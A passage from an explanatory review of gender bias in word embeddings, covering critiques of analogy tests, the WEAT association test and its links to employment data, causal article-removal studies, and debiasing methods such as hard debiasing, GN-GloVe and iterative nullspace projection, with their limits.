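Manzini and colleagues corrected the mistake and changed their examples in two later versions. For the last version, they trained five embeddings on the same text and kept only analogies that all five produced. This protects against random variation between training runs, but not against choosing the most striking results afterwards. Nissim and colleagues could not reasonably reproduce four of the six new examples with any of three formulas, even among the first ten answers. For "christian is to familial as muslim is to what?", the reported answer was "warzone". With 3CosAdd, "warzone" had an average position of 7,172,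 and the top answers were "familial", "domestic" and "marital". It is unclear which formula Manzini and colleagues used, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Their main subject was a method for removing bias, which they evaluated with a different measure.

The examples still spread, and the president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed analogies from this work in his opening speech at its 2019 conference. Nissim and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports an answer from further down a list also report every answer ranked above it.

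### Why "doctor" is weak evidence of neutrality

When the unrestricted search returns "doctor", that doesn't establish that the embedding treats the word as gender-neutral, because the search repeats words from the question for nearly every kind of analogy. On the standard test of almost 20,000 analogies, Nissim and colleagues found that letting the search repeat words cut the accuracy of 3CosAdd, averaged over the test's categories, from 0.71 to 0.21. Accuracy on plurals such as "banana" and "bananas" fell from 86% to 5%, and accuracy on family words, which test gender directly, fell from 85% to 33%. The search even answers "Man is to king as woman is to what?" with "king", which is clearly not a gender-neutral word.

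*Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) had found the same behaviour in embeddings built from Wikipedia and other web pages. For the question "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?", an unrestricted search would typically return "scream". The search returned the word that the analogy was supposed to transform in 93% of cases, and another word from the question in a further 5%.

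Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out why. For vectors of length 1, a new word d beats the repeated word b only if

(c − a) · (d − b) > 1 − cos(b, d)

The left side measures how well the step from b to d matches the step from a to c. The right side is the distance from b to d, which the match has to exceed for d to outscore b, because b has a similarity of 1 with itself. In the invented example, the left side is 0.12 for "nurse" and the right side is 0.20, so "doctor" still ranks above "nurse".

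The title analogy can be checked in the same way, using similarities from Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*. The cosine between "man" and "woman" is 0.77, which makes the distance between them √(2 − 2 × 0.77), or about 0.68. The cosine between "computer programmer" and "homemaker" is 0.50, so their distance is 1. To win without the rule, "homemaker" needs

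0.68 × 1 × cos(woman − man, homemaker − computer programmer) > 0.50

and the last cosine would have to exceed 0.74. Zhang and colleagues found that the differences within the ten gender pairs from 2016, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", have an average cosine of only 0.5 with one another. So "homemaker" would have to match the step from "man" to "woman" better than pairs that are gendered by definition usually match each other. An embedding could contain a strong stereotype and still fail to meet this standard.

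Fournier and colleagues also partly defend the idea behind analogies. They measured how often the differences within two real word pairs were more parallel than the differences within two shuffled pairs, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. For grammatical endings in the Google News embedding, the figure was 85%. Accuracy on these relations in the unrestricted analogy test was only 10%, so the test misses relations that the embedding contains. However, the figure was only 56% for facts such as capitals and 54% for relations such as synonyms and opposites. Regular directions are therefore much weaker for meaning than for grammar, which is another reason for caution about analogies between occupations.

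### Does "homemaker" have anything to do with gender?

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that the search returns "homemaker" because it is similar to "computer programmer", not because of gender. If "man" and "woman" have nearly the same vector, subtracting one and adding the other changes little, so the search returns a close neighbour of the starting word. For example, "Man is to apple as woman is to what?" gives "apples". They tested the first words of 550 pairs unrelated to gender, such as singulars and plurals, in questions of this kind. The search returned the second word for 22% of all pairs and 76% of the singular-plural pairs. "Computer programmer" and "homemaker" also have a similarity of 0.50, far above the average of 0.13 for random pairs. Since the two words have no obvious connection, Zhang and colleagues suspect that this high similarity is noise.

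Linzen's results give this some support. On plurals, he got 70% right by ignoring the first two words of the question and returning the nearest neighbour of the third. He still got 45% right when he reversed the direction from the first word to the second. So a correct answer doesn't prove that this direction produced it.

But similarity to "doctor" can't be the whole explanation, because swapping "man" and "woman" changes the answers. Without the rule, the top ten answers that Nissim and colleagues list for going from "man" to "woman" include "nurse", "nurse practitioner" and "midwife". Those for going from "woman" to "man" include "surgeon", "cardiologist" and "neurosurgeon". Both lists begin with "doctor", and the difference between them is better evidence of a gender association than any single answer. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether "homemaker" still comes first for "computer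 programmer" when the gender words are left out or swapped, so it is unclear how much of that result comes from similarity and how much from gender.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the rule

Nissim and colleagues object to using analogies to measure human biases in embeddings, though they do not dispute that embeddings contain such biases. In their 2019 work on debiasing, Gonen and Goldberg likewise dismissed the analogies as "party tricks" while arguing that the bias was deep-seated.

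The 2016 occupation scores involve no search, so "doctor" can fall midway between "she" and "he". The crowd's ratings of those occupations are also unaffected by the rule that paired words must differ. The ratings of the 150 pairs are less reliable, because the generator could produce only pairs of different words. Workers could say that a pair was not a stereotype, but they never saw "she is to doctor as he is to doctor".

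The scores also have a weakness, because they depend on the pair of gender words used. Zhang and colleagues scored 320 occupations with each of the ten pairs separately, and only about a quarter fell on the same side, male or female, with every pair. Even with "she" and "he", "surgeon" was male and "surgeons" was female. They also tested traits from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 list of qualities that people considered desirable in women or in men. Agreement with the list was 0.35 for "she" and "he" and 0.07 for "woman" and "man", where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These results make the position of any one occupation doubtful, especially near the middle. They are weaker evidence against the gender direction that Bolukbasi and colleagues built from all ten pairs, since averaging should remove some of the noise and Zhang and colleagues did not test that combination.

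Recent papers still refer to the analogies. *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) uses the arithmetic of word vectors to introduce the topic of gender bias. The literature review in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) cites a 21.4% improvement on gender-related analogies as a success for one debiasing method, alongside Gonen and Goldberg's doubts about such methods. The original test is awkward to run on newer models, because a word no longer has a single vector to add or subtract. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes measuring bias in the older embeddings with projections onto a gender direction and statistical tests of association.

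## Do the stereotypes come from the training text, and do they match the real world?

The associations in word embeddings resemble those that psychologists find in people, and they correlate with the share of women in different occupations. Researchers confirmed that the text is a cause by deleting articles and retraining the embedding. But the best-known figure overstates how closely the associations match employment, and training does more than copy how often words appear together.

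### From reaction times to word vectors

The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists introduced in 1998, measures how quickly people sort words. A participant might press one key for flowers and pleasant words and another for insects and unpleasant words. In a second round, the pleasant and unpleasant words swap keys. Most people are faster in the first round, and psychologists interpret the difference as a sign that they associate flowers with pleasantness. Participants don't report their beliefs, so they can show an association that they would reject as an opinion.

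Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, made the same comparison for word vectors, with cosine similarity in place of speed. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. In the test of career and family, X contains eight male names such as "John" and "Paul", Y contains eight female names such as "Amy" and "Joan", A contains career words such as "salary" and "office", and B contains family words such as "home" and "wedding". Each name w gets the score

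s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

A positive score means that the name lies nearer the career words. The effect size compares the two groups of names:

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

To check whether chance could explain the difference, the test recomputes it for all 12,870 ways of splitting the 16 names into two groups of eight. The p-value is the share of splits that produce a larger difference than the split into male and female names.

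These were the results for gender, next to those of the original studies of people:

| Test | d in people | d in the embedding | p in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names, with career and family words | 0.72 (39,000 people) | 1.81 | 0.001 |
| Math and arts words, with male and female words | 0.82 (28,000 people) | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| Science and arts words, with male and female words | 1.47 (91 people) | 1.24 | 0.01 |

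The embedding was a GloVe model trained on 840 billion words from web pages. Caliskan and colleagues reported in their 2016 draft that the Google News embedding also gave large, statistically significant effects in every test.

Caliskan and colleagues point out that the two columns of effect sizes are on different scales, because one describes people and the other describes words. WEAT's effect size, d, also can't exceed 2. If every male name scored 0.01 and every female name −0.01, the averages would differ by 0.02, the standard deviation would be 0.01, and d would be 2. It would still be 2 if the scores were ten times larger. So d measures how cleanly the two groups separate, and it can be high even when the difference in cosines is tiny. The name's gender accounts for more than 80% of the variation in the 16 scores when d is 1.81, and less than a third when d is 1.06.

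Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from the psychology studies, so they had little room to pick striking examples, which is an advantage over analogies. They also replicated every IAT they tried, including harmless ones such as the test on flowers and insects.

But the result for names depends on which names are tested. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) repeated the test with longer lists of work and family words from a dictionary that psychologists use for text analysis. The original 16 names separated as before, but with a much larger list of baby names, male and female names differed only slightly. This may be partly because many of the added names are presumably rare, and rare words have less reliable vectors. Either way, the figure of 1.81 applies to 16 common names and isn't an estimate for names in general.

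The associations extend far beyond web pages and news. Charlesworth and Banaji (2021) found consistent gender stereotypes in more than 65 million words from books, films, television, and conversations among children and adults. Their lists covered more than 300 occupations and 600 personality traits. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applies the three gender tests to Wikipedia in 82 languages and to web pages in 75. The pattern in its title suggests the strength of the associations depends on whose text the embedding is trained on, although richer countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways.

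### How closely do the vectors match employment?

To compare the embedding with the workforce, Caliskan and colleagues gave each occupation word w the score

(average of cos(w, female words) − average of cos(w, male words)) / (standard deviation of cos(w, all of these words))

The scores of 50 occupations correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in US labour statistics for 2015. The researchers also scored 50 first names that both women and men use, such as "Kelly" and "Taylor", and these scores correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 census.

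Other researchers found weaker correlations. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) compared the Google News embedding with US figures for 2015. Sutton and colleagues used official UK statistics and an embedding of Wikipedia and international newswire reports.

| Study | Text | Employment data | Correlation | Share of variation |
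|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan and colleagues | Web pages | US, 50 occupations | 0.90 | 81% |
| Garg and colleagues | Google News | US | 0.71 | 50% |
| Sutton and colleagues | Wikipedia and newswire | UK, 62 occupations | 0.57 | 32% |

The studies differ in their text, occupations, gender words and formulas, so it isn't possible to say which difference matters most. The choice of occupations is one candidate. According to their 2016 draft, Caliskan and colleagues shortened job titles to one word, such as "engineer" for "chemical engineer", because GloVe has no vectors for phrases, and dropped the titles they couldn't shorten.

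Words with several meanings can also cause mismatches with employment data. In the UK study, "secretary" was among the occupations with the strongest male association, although most office secretaries are women. Newswire reports probably use the word more often for politicians, such as a foreign secretary. The training text was also not specifically British, so a perfect match with UK employment was unlikely. The UK paper later reports the correlation as 53%, without explaining why this differs from its earlier figure.

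Comparing whole vectors may weaken the match with real employment. Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, examined which context words moved each occupation towards one gender in an embedding of Wikipedia. "Laborer" moved towards the female side partly because it shares contexts with "seamstress" and "housework", which is weak evidence that labourers are women. They then estimated only how directly each occupation was associated with words such as "she", and the results correlated better with US employment figures for every kind of embedding they tried. Caliskan and colleagues had preferred embeddings because an earlier pilot study got much weaker results from raw counts. The two findings are compatible because Rekabsaz and colleagues used normalized estimates, which in some cases they reconstructed from the embeddings.

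### A century of books

One year of employment data can't show whether the associations change when the workforce does. Garg and colleagues therefore used nine embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, that other researchers had built from American books and other historical texts. They averaged the vectors of words for women into one vector, f, and those of words for men into another, m. The gender association of an occupation w was then

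|w − m| − |w − f|

which is positive if w lies nearer the words for women.

In every decade, this score correlated with women's share of each occupation in the US census. A single line fitted to all the decades accounted for 24% of the variation, and letting the line shift from decade to decade raised this only to 30%. A given score therefore corresponded to roughly the same share of women early and late in the century. But because most of the variation remained unexplained, the score of any one occupation is a poor guide to its share of women.

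The averages follow the census more closely. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, the average association of occupations moved from the male side towards balance as women entered more of them. Attitudes, laws and the people writing books also changed in that period, and any of these could have affected both employment and the text, so the trend doesn't prove that one caused the other. In each decade, occupations with equal numbers of women and men were still closer to the male words, so the share of women in an occupation can't fully explain its association.

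Garg and colleagues also compared the Google News embedding with crowd workers' stereotype ratings of occupations from the 2016 study of analogies. The ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the embedding, and women's actual share of the jobs accounted for 45%. The 2016 study found a looser match with the ratings, but it used a different measure and included occupations that have no census figures.

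They then asked whether the embedding and the crowd departed from the census in the same way. For each occupation, they predicted the embedding's score from the share of women and recorded the error, then did the same for the crowd's rating. The two sets of errors correlated at 0.81. If people thought of an occupation as more female than the census figures implied, the embedding usually placed it further towards the female side too. This is good evidence that the embedding contains stereotypes as well as facts about employment, though it isn't conclusive, because a census category that fits a word badly would push both errors in the same direction.

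The match with human ratings was much weaker for adjectives. Garg and colleagues used surveys from 1977 and 1990 in which people rated how strongly they associated adjectives such as "headstrong" and "fickle" with women or men. The embeddings of those decades shared as little as 10% of their variation with the ratings. Some individual changes are still easy to recognize, such as that of "hysterical", which was among the five adjectives with the strongest female association in 1920 but wasn't in the top hundred by 1990.

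### Reporting bias

A close match between text and employment isn't guaranteed, because people tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what readers will assume. This tendency, called reporting bias, probably explains why "male nurse" appears more often in text than "female nurse".

Reporting bias can make a mostly female occupation look mostly male. Suppose newspapers mention 1,000 nurses, of whom 900 are women and 100 are men. Reporters write "male nurse" for 30 of the men and "female nurse" for 9 of the women. Someone who counted these phrases would conclude that men outnumber women by more than three to one. But if the reporters also use one pronoun for each nurse, the text contains "she" 900 times and "he" 100 times. English writers can hardly avoid pronouns, so reporting bias affects pronouns much less than descriptions. An embedding learns from both, and in this example the pronouns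 would easily outweigh the phrases.

Even with accurate pronouns, an occupation with equal numbers of men and women would appear more male in the embedding than in the census if writers wrote about the men more often. That could explain the extra male association that Garg and colleagues found in every decade, though comparing embeddings with employment figures can't confirm it.

### Removing articles and training again

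All of the evidence so far is correlational. The surest way to find out whether particular texts cause an association is to remove them, train the embedding again and see what changes. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, define the contribution of a document as

WEAT score with the document − WEAT score without it

Their main collection was 20 years of *New York Times* articles. Retraining the embedding without each article in turn would have taken far too long, so they estimated each article's contribution in three steps.

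1. The table of word counts from which GloVe learns is the sum of the tables for the individual articles. To remove an article, the program subtracts its table.
2. The program estimates how the vectors would respond. It uses influence functions, a statistical method for approximating the effect of a small change in the data without retraining:

   new vector ≈ old vector − H⁻¹ × (change in the gradient)

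The gradient measures how the training error changes as the vector moves, and H measures how sharply the error curves. Brunet and colleagues treat all the other quantities in the model as fixed, so the program can update each word separately. The program then recalculates WEAT with the new vectors. It needs new vectors only for the few dozen words in the test.

The researchers then checked the estimates by removing articles and retraining. They removed articles in sets because a single article usually has a smaller effect than the random variation between two training runs. In every setup, the estimates accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the real changes.

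With all the articles, the effect size for science and arts was 1.14, so science words had the stronger male association. Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to this association, or 0.07% of the collection, reversed it. Removing the top 10,000, less than 1%, cut the effect size in a word2vec embedding from 1.35 to 0.11, even though the researchers had chosen those articles for their effect on GloVe. Removing random sets of articles changed a score significantly in only 2 of 36 cases, compared with 38 of 40 for sets chosen for their effect.

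Most of the 50 most influential articles made intuitive sense. Those that strengthened the association included obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all of them men. An article about unequal pay and recognition for women in astronomy weakened it, as did interviews with female doctors and scientists. But some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms. An article that never mentions physics can evidently change the association of "physics" by changing the vectors of the words around it.

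These experiments are the strongest evidence that the text causes the association, because they changed the text and kept the training method the same. The original score reflects the balance between articles that strengthen the association and articles that weaken it. Removing only the articles that strengthen it most leaves the weakening articles to outweigh the rest, and removing weakening articles would have made the association stronger. The results therefore don't show that 0.07% of the articles created the stereotype.

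Brunet and colleagues also found that many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their sets. A few articles can move a rare word's vector far, and because WEAT averages over short lists, one or two such words can shift the whole score. Some of the large effect therefore reflects a weakness of the test. But removing the same articles also shifted the science and arts words along a gender direction in the expected way.

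### Can WEAT overstate bias?

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, identify a different weakness. In an idealized embedding, the dot product of two vectors reflects how much more often the two words occur together than chance would predict. By this standard, a word w is unbiased between "man" and "woman" if

w · man = w · woman

WEAT uses the cosine between two word vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and frequent words tend to have longer vectors. Suppose an unbiased word w has a dot product of 6 with both "man" and "woman", and the vectors for w, "man" and "woman" have lengths 4, 4 and 3. The cosine with "man" is 6/16, or 0.375, and the cosine with "woman" is 6/12, or 0.5, so w appears to have a female association although it has none in the text. The two cosines are equal for an unbiased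 word only if "man" and "woman" are equally frequent.

This proves that WEAT can show a bias where none exists. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that it systematically overestimates bias, which is a stronger claim than the proof supports. In the same example, raising the dot product with "man" to 7 gives w a real male association, but its cosine with "man" rises only to 0.44, so w still appears female. Unequal frequencies can therefore hide or reverse a real bias as well as produce a false one. For gender, the problem is probably small in most cases because, as Ethayarajh and colleagues note, pairs such as "man" and "woman" are usually about equally common.

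The paper also shows that with one word in each set, the effect size is always 2 or −2. "Door" has a stronger male association than "curtain" if the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", and a stronger female association if they are "man" and "woman". The paper describes both results as highly significant. But two target words can be split into two groups in only two ways, so the p-value must be 0 or 0.5 and is uninformative. The example is a good warning against choosing words to get a result, but it is a much weaker objection to tests with eight words in each set.

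### Comparing the embedding with its own text

Ethayarajh and colleagues propose an alternative measure, the relational inner product association (RIPA):

RIPA(w) = w · g

Here g is the gender direction, calculated from the same ten word pairs as in 2016. The 2016 study scaled every word vector to length 1, and RIPA keeps the original lengths. If g is simply the direction from "woman" to "man", and the embedding reproduces the text perfectly, then RIPA is proportional to

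log [p(w | man) / p(w | woman)]

where p(w | man) is the probability of finding w near "man". The result is positive for a male association and negative for a female one. A researcher can calculate this ratio by counting words, without using the embedding. The difference between the two numbers is an estimate of what training added or lost.

The researchers did this for a skip-gram embedding of Wikipedia. The figures in the first three rows below are averages taken regardless of whether the association is male or female.

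| Words | In the text | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 200 neutral words, chosen at random | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| 68 words from stereotyped analogies | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words from analogies that are gendered by definition | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| king | 0.058 | 0.200 |

On average, training did not make neutral words more gendered than they were in the text. Words that were gendered by stereotype or by definition became about twice as gendered, an effect that researchers studying image models call bias amplification. Individual words varied a lot. "Doctor" had a weak female association in the text and an even weaker one in the embedding, while "architect" was associated with one gender in the text and the other in the embedding.

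Ethayarajh and colleagues explain the increase by noting that two words can have close vectors either because they occur near each other or because they occur near the same other words. "King" and "man" share many neighbours, so their vectors are closer than their co-occurrence alone would make them. "Nurse" and "woman" presumably share many too, whereas a neutral word has no such gendered neighbours. This fits Brunet and colleagues' finding that articles can influence a word they don't contain.

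This study compares the embedding with the text behind it, so it can separate the two contributions, which a comparison with employment figures can't do. But it relies on idealized assumptions, and Ethayarajh and colleagues had to estimate two constants to put the text and the embedding on the same scale. Different constants would change the size of the increase. The contrast between neutral and gendered words is more reliable, because rescaling the figures for the text would affect all three groups about equally.

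van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, instead watched the associations develop. They trained a small language model on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and saved copies of it along the way. The average gender association of 54 occupations grew throughout training, and fastest during the first half of the first pass through the text. "Nurse" acquired its female association earlier than "receptionist". The researchers suspect that frequency is the reason, since "nurse" appears 783 times in the text and "receptionist" only 66 times. They did not change the frequencies and retrain, so this remains a hypothesis.

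### Models that don't copy word by word

The simplest account of learned stereotypes is that a model copies the gender that usually goes with each word in its training data. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, tested this account on models that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. If a speaker says "I have become a student", an Italian translation has to use either the feminine "diventata" or the masculine "diventato", and the English words don't indicate which. The researchers chose models trained on a single public dataset so they could count how often each form appeared in it. On average, the masculine form made up about 70% of the occurrences.

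A model that copied the data word by word would always choose the more common form. The more accurate of the two types of model often didn't:

| Language | Feminine translations that used the rarer form | Masculine translations that used the more common form |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 173 of 197 | 221 of 243 |
| French | 130 of 152 | 187 of 203 |
| Italian | 140 of 152 | 192 of 205 |

These figures alone are weak evidence about stereotypes, because the models also received the speaker's audio. If a woman's voice leads a model to choose "diventata", the model has used evidence that a written sentence wouldn't contain. It may still have learned the usual gender of each word and overridden it because of the voice.

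Conti and colleagues therefore replaced the audio signal inside the models with zeros, which left only the part that predicts the next word of the translation. In the more accurate type of model, the average preference for the masculine form was then between 74% and 81%, higher than its share of the training data. For "diventato", the preference was 85%, although the word made up only 57% of the relevant cases in the data. With the audio restored, the same model gave "diventata" a probability of 99%. The researchers conclude that the models learned a general preference for masculine forms and did not memorize the usual gender of each term. The other type of model had a weaker preference without audio, about 63%, so learning doesn't always exaggerate the imbalance in the data.

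Removing the audio shows what each part of a trained model contributes, but not which training examples produced the masculine preference. Finding those examples would require changing the data and retraining, as Brunet and colleagues did. The study also concerns grammatical forms in a few hundred translated terms, not occupations in an embedding. The general preference could still come from the training data, where masculine forms were more common overall. The results suggest that balancing the examples for one word at a time might not be enough, because a model can apply a pattern from the whole dataset to a word whose own examples are nearly balanced.

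## Can stereotypes be removed from an embedding?

Researchers can remove the gender direction from an embedding completely, but much of the stereotyping remains. "Nurse" and "receptionist" stay close to each other even when neither is closer to "she" than to "he". Later methods erase these associations more thoroughly but discard more of the embedding's other information.

### The 2016 repair

Bolukbasi and colleagues called their method hard debiasing. It starts from the gender direction g, which they had calculated from ten word pairs, and changes the vectors in two steps.

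Neutralising applies to every word that ought to be neutral. It removes the part of the vector that lies along g and scales the rest back to length 1:

new w = (w − (w · g)g) / |w − (w · g)g|

Equalising applies to pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", which should keep their gender but differ in nothing else. The program averages the two vectors and removes the gender part of the average, which gives a vector ν. The two words then become

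ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g and ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g

Here is an invented example in three dimensions, where the first number is the gender component:

| | Original | After neutralising | After equalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| babysit | (0.60, 0.80, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| grandmother | (0.48, 0.80, 0.36) | unchanged | (0.51, 0.70, 0.50) |
| grandfather | (−0.48, 0.60, 0.64) | unchanged | (−0.51, 0.70, 0.50) |
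| Cosine of "babysit" and "grandmother" | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Cosine of "babysit" and "grandfather" | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Neutralising "babysit" isn't enough, because "grandmother" and "grandfather" also differ in their second and third numbers. Equalising removes that difference, but it also removes some real distinctions. For example, only "grandfather" is also used as a verb, which matters to a program that predicts text.

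Somebody also has to decide which words are neutral. The researchers used dictionary definitions and their own judgment to pick 218 gender-specific words, then trained a classifier to find more among the embedding's 3 million entries. This gave 6,449 gender-specific words, and the method treated the rest as neutral. They admit that some choices were subjective. For example, "nursing" can mean a profession, which is neutral, or nursing a baby, which is gender-specific. The classifier also made a fair number of mistakes, with an F-score of 0.63 out of a perfect 1.

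### What the repair achieved

Hard debiasing reduced the share of the top 150 analogies that crowd workers judged stereotypical from 19% to 6%. The debiased embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse", and still paired "ovarian cancer" with "prostate cancer".

The drop is less impressive than it looks, because the test measures bias along nearly the same direction that the method removes. Once the method has equalised "she" and "he", the difference between their vectors lies entirely along g. The difference between two neutralised words has no component along g, so its cosine with the difference between "she" and "he" is 0. A pair such as "sewing" and "carpentry" therefore scores 0 in the analogy generator, whatever other associations the two words still have. The remaining stereotyped pairs presumably contained at least one word that the method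 had classed as gender-specific.

The repair had almost no effect on standard benchmarks. Scores on two tests of word similarity went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the score on an analogy test stayed at 57.0. But performance can drop more on other tasks. In *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, hard debiasing cut accuracy from 94.9% to 85.5% on a task of sorting words into categories such as sports and entertainment.

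### Softer and earlier interventions

Bolukbasi and colleagues also offered a soft version, for uses where equalising would lose too much. It applies a single linear transformation to all the vectors and chooses the transformation that minimizes

(change in the dot products between words)² + λ × (gender component left in neutral words)²

with both terms summed over all the words concerned. A large λ removes the gender component entirely, as neutralising does, and a small one protects the original similarities. With λ = 0.2, the soft version reduced stereotyped analogies less than the hard one did.

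In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) intervened earlier, during training. They objected that the 2016 repair inherits every mistake of the classifier that picks the neutral words, and that it deletes gender information that medicine and social science need. Their gender-neutral GloVe (GN-GloVe) reserves one number in each vector for gender. Training minimizes the usual GloVe error plus two terms. One pushes words such as "mother" and "father" apart in the reserved number, and the other penalizes any gender component in the remaining numbers of neutral words. Anyone who doesn't want the gender information can then drop the reserved number.

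GN-GloVe removed less gender bias than hard debiasing by the 2016 measure. The average gender component of occupations was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing. But GN-GloVe was better at distinguishing definitions from stereotypes. In a test of which of four word pairs best matched "he" and "she", it picked the pair that was gendered by definition, such as "waiter" and "waitress", 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% after hard debiasing. GN-GloVe had been trained on most of those pairs. On 40 questions with pairs it had not been trained on, it scored 75%, compared with 57.5% for ordinary GloVe.

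### Recovering the old gender

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for remaining bias in both embeddings without relying on the gender direction. They used the original embedding only to label words as female or male, then checked whether those labels could still be recovered from the repaired one.

One test used a standard program to sort the 500 most female and 500 most male words into two clusters by position alone. Another trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and used it to predict the original gender of the other 4,000. A third counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally been male, and correlated this count with the word's own original gender score. The tests excluded words that are gendered by definition.

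| Test | Google News, original | Google News, repaired | GloVe, original | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match old gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier recovers old gender | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Neighbour correlation, occupations | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

"Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The results of the three WEAT tests for gender, which used first names to represent women and men, also remained statistically significant in both embeddings. The science and arts result was only just significant in the repaired Google News embedding (p = 0.047).

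*Exploring Human Gender Stereotypes with Word Association Test* (Du, Wu and Lan, 2019) compared embeddings with people's word associations. It used a dataset in which more than 80,000 participants wrote down the first words that came to mind when they saw a cue. Du and colleagues followed these associations outwards from words such as "he" and "she" to calculate a gender score for each of about 12,000 words. The correlation between these scores and the embedding's own fell from 0.35 to 0.05 after hard debiasing. It was barely lower for GN-GloVe (0.34) than for ordinary GloVe (0.38), which may be because the reserved gender number was not dropped. Du and colleagues do not mention dropping it.

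Du and colleagues conclude that neither method removes stereotypes completely. This seems harsh on hard debiasing, since a correlation of 0.05 accounts for only 0.25% of the variation and is significant only because the test covered 11,311 words. Their result doesn't contradict Gonen and Goldberg's, however, because it measures each word's distances to explicitly gendered words, which debiasing equalises.

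### Why one direction is not enough

The similarity of two words splits into a gender part and a remainder:

w · v = (w · g)(v · g) + w⊥ · v⊥

where w⊥ is what is left of w without its gender component. Neutralising deletes only the first product, which is usually small. The average occupation in the Google News embedding has a gender component of 0.08, and 0.08 × 0.08 is 0.0064.

Removing the gender component changes similarities only modestly, even for strongly gendered words. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a gender component of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.5. Removing gender subtracts 0.09, and scaling the vectors back to length 1 gives a similarity of 0.41/0.91, or 0.45. If a male occupation has a component of −0.3 and a similarity to "nurse" of 0.1, that similarity rises to 0.19/0.91, or 0.21. The groups have moved closer together, but "nurse" is still much closer to "receptionist"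 than to the male occupation.

The rest of the vector still reveals a word's old gender association because the text links gender to many other things. If "nurse" and "receptionist" occur in similar sentences about similar people, many of their 300 numbers will be alike. Deleting g is a little like deleting the gender column from a table that still lists everyone's height and shoe size. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but doesn't determine it.

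Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed part of this problem, which they called indirect bias. They listed reducing it among their goals and reported an example. After the repair, "receptionist" and "waitress" dropped out of the five occupations nearest "softball", and "infielder" and "major leaguer" moved up, although "bookkeeper" stayed on the list. Gonen and Goldberg acknowledge this in a footnote, but object that the 2016 study never measured how widespread indirect bias was before and after the repair. The study's formula for indirect bias could not have been used for that comparison, because it always gives 0 for two neutralised words.

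It is also debatable how much of what Gonen and Goldberg found should count as bias. Their most female words included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "petite", and their most male ones included "rookie" and "training camp". Words about clothing and words about sport would form separate clusters even in an embedding with no stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues explicitly wanted to keep such groups together, so the clustering test partly penalizes their repair for working as intended. The 92.5% does show that a program could still work out which gender these words were associated with before the repair, which matters if the program is sorting job applications, but it doesn't measure how much stereotyping survived.

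### Later methods and the same tests

*Null It Out* (2020), by Gonen, Goldberg and others, removes more directions. It trains a linear classifier, which separates groups with a flat boundary, to recognize a word's original gender association. It then removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats this 35 times on GloVe. Learning the directions from data helped. A new linear classifier was 54.4% accurate after ten learned directions were removed, compared with 80.7% after the ten pair differences from 2016 were removed.

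After all 35 rounds, the clusters no longer matched gender, a linear classifier predicted gender with 49.3% accuracy, and none of the three WEAT tests was significant. Even the kind of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used performed at chance. But a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, and the neighbour correlation for occupations only fell from 0.85 to 0.73. *Null It Out* offers a partly benign explanation for the remaining correlation, which is that "chemist" will look male as long as it lies near other scientific words that leaned male in the original embedding.

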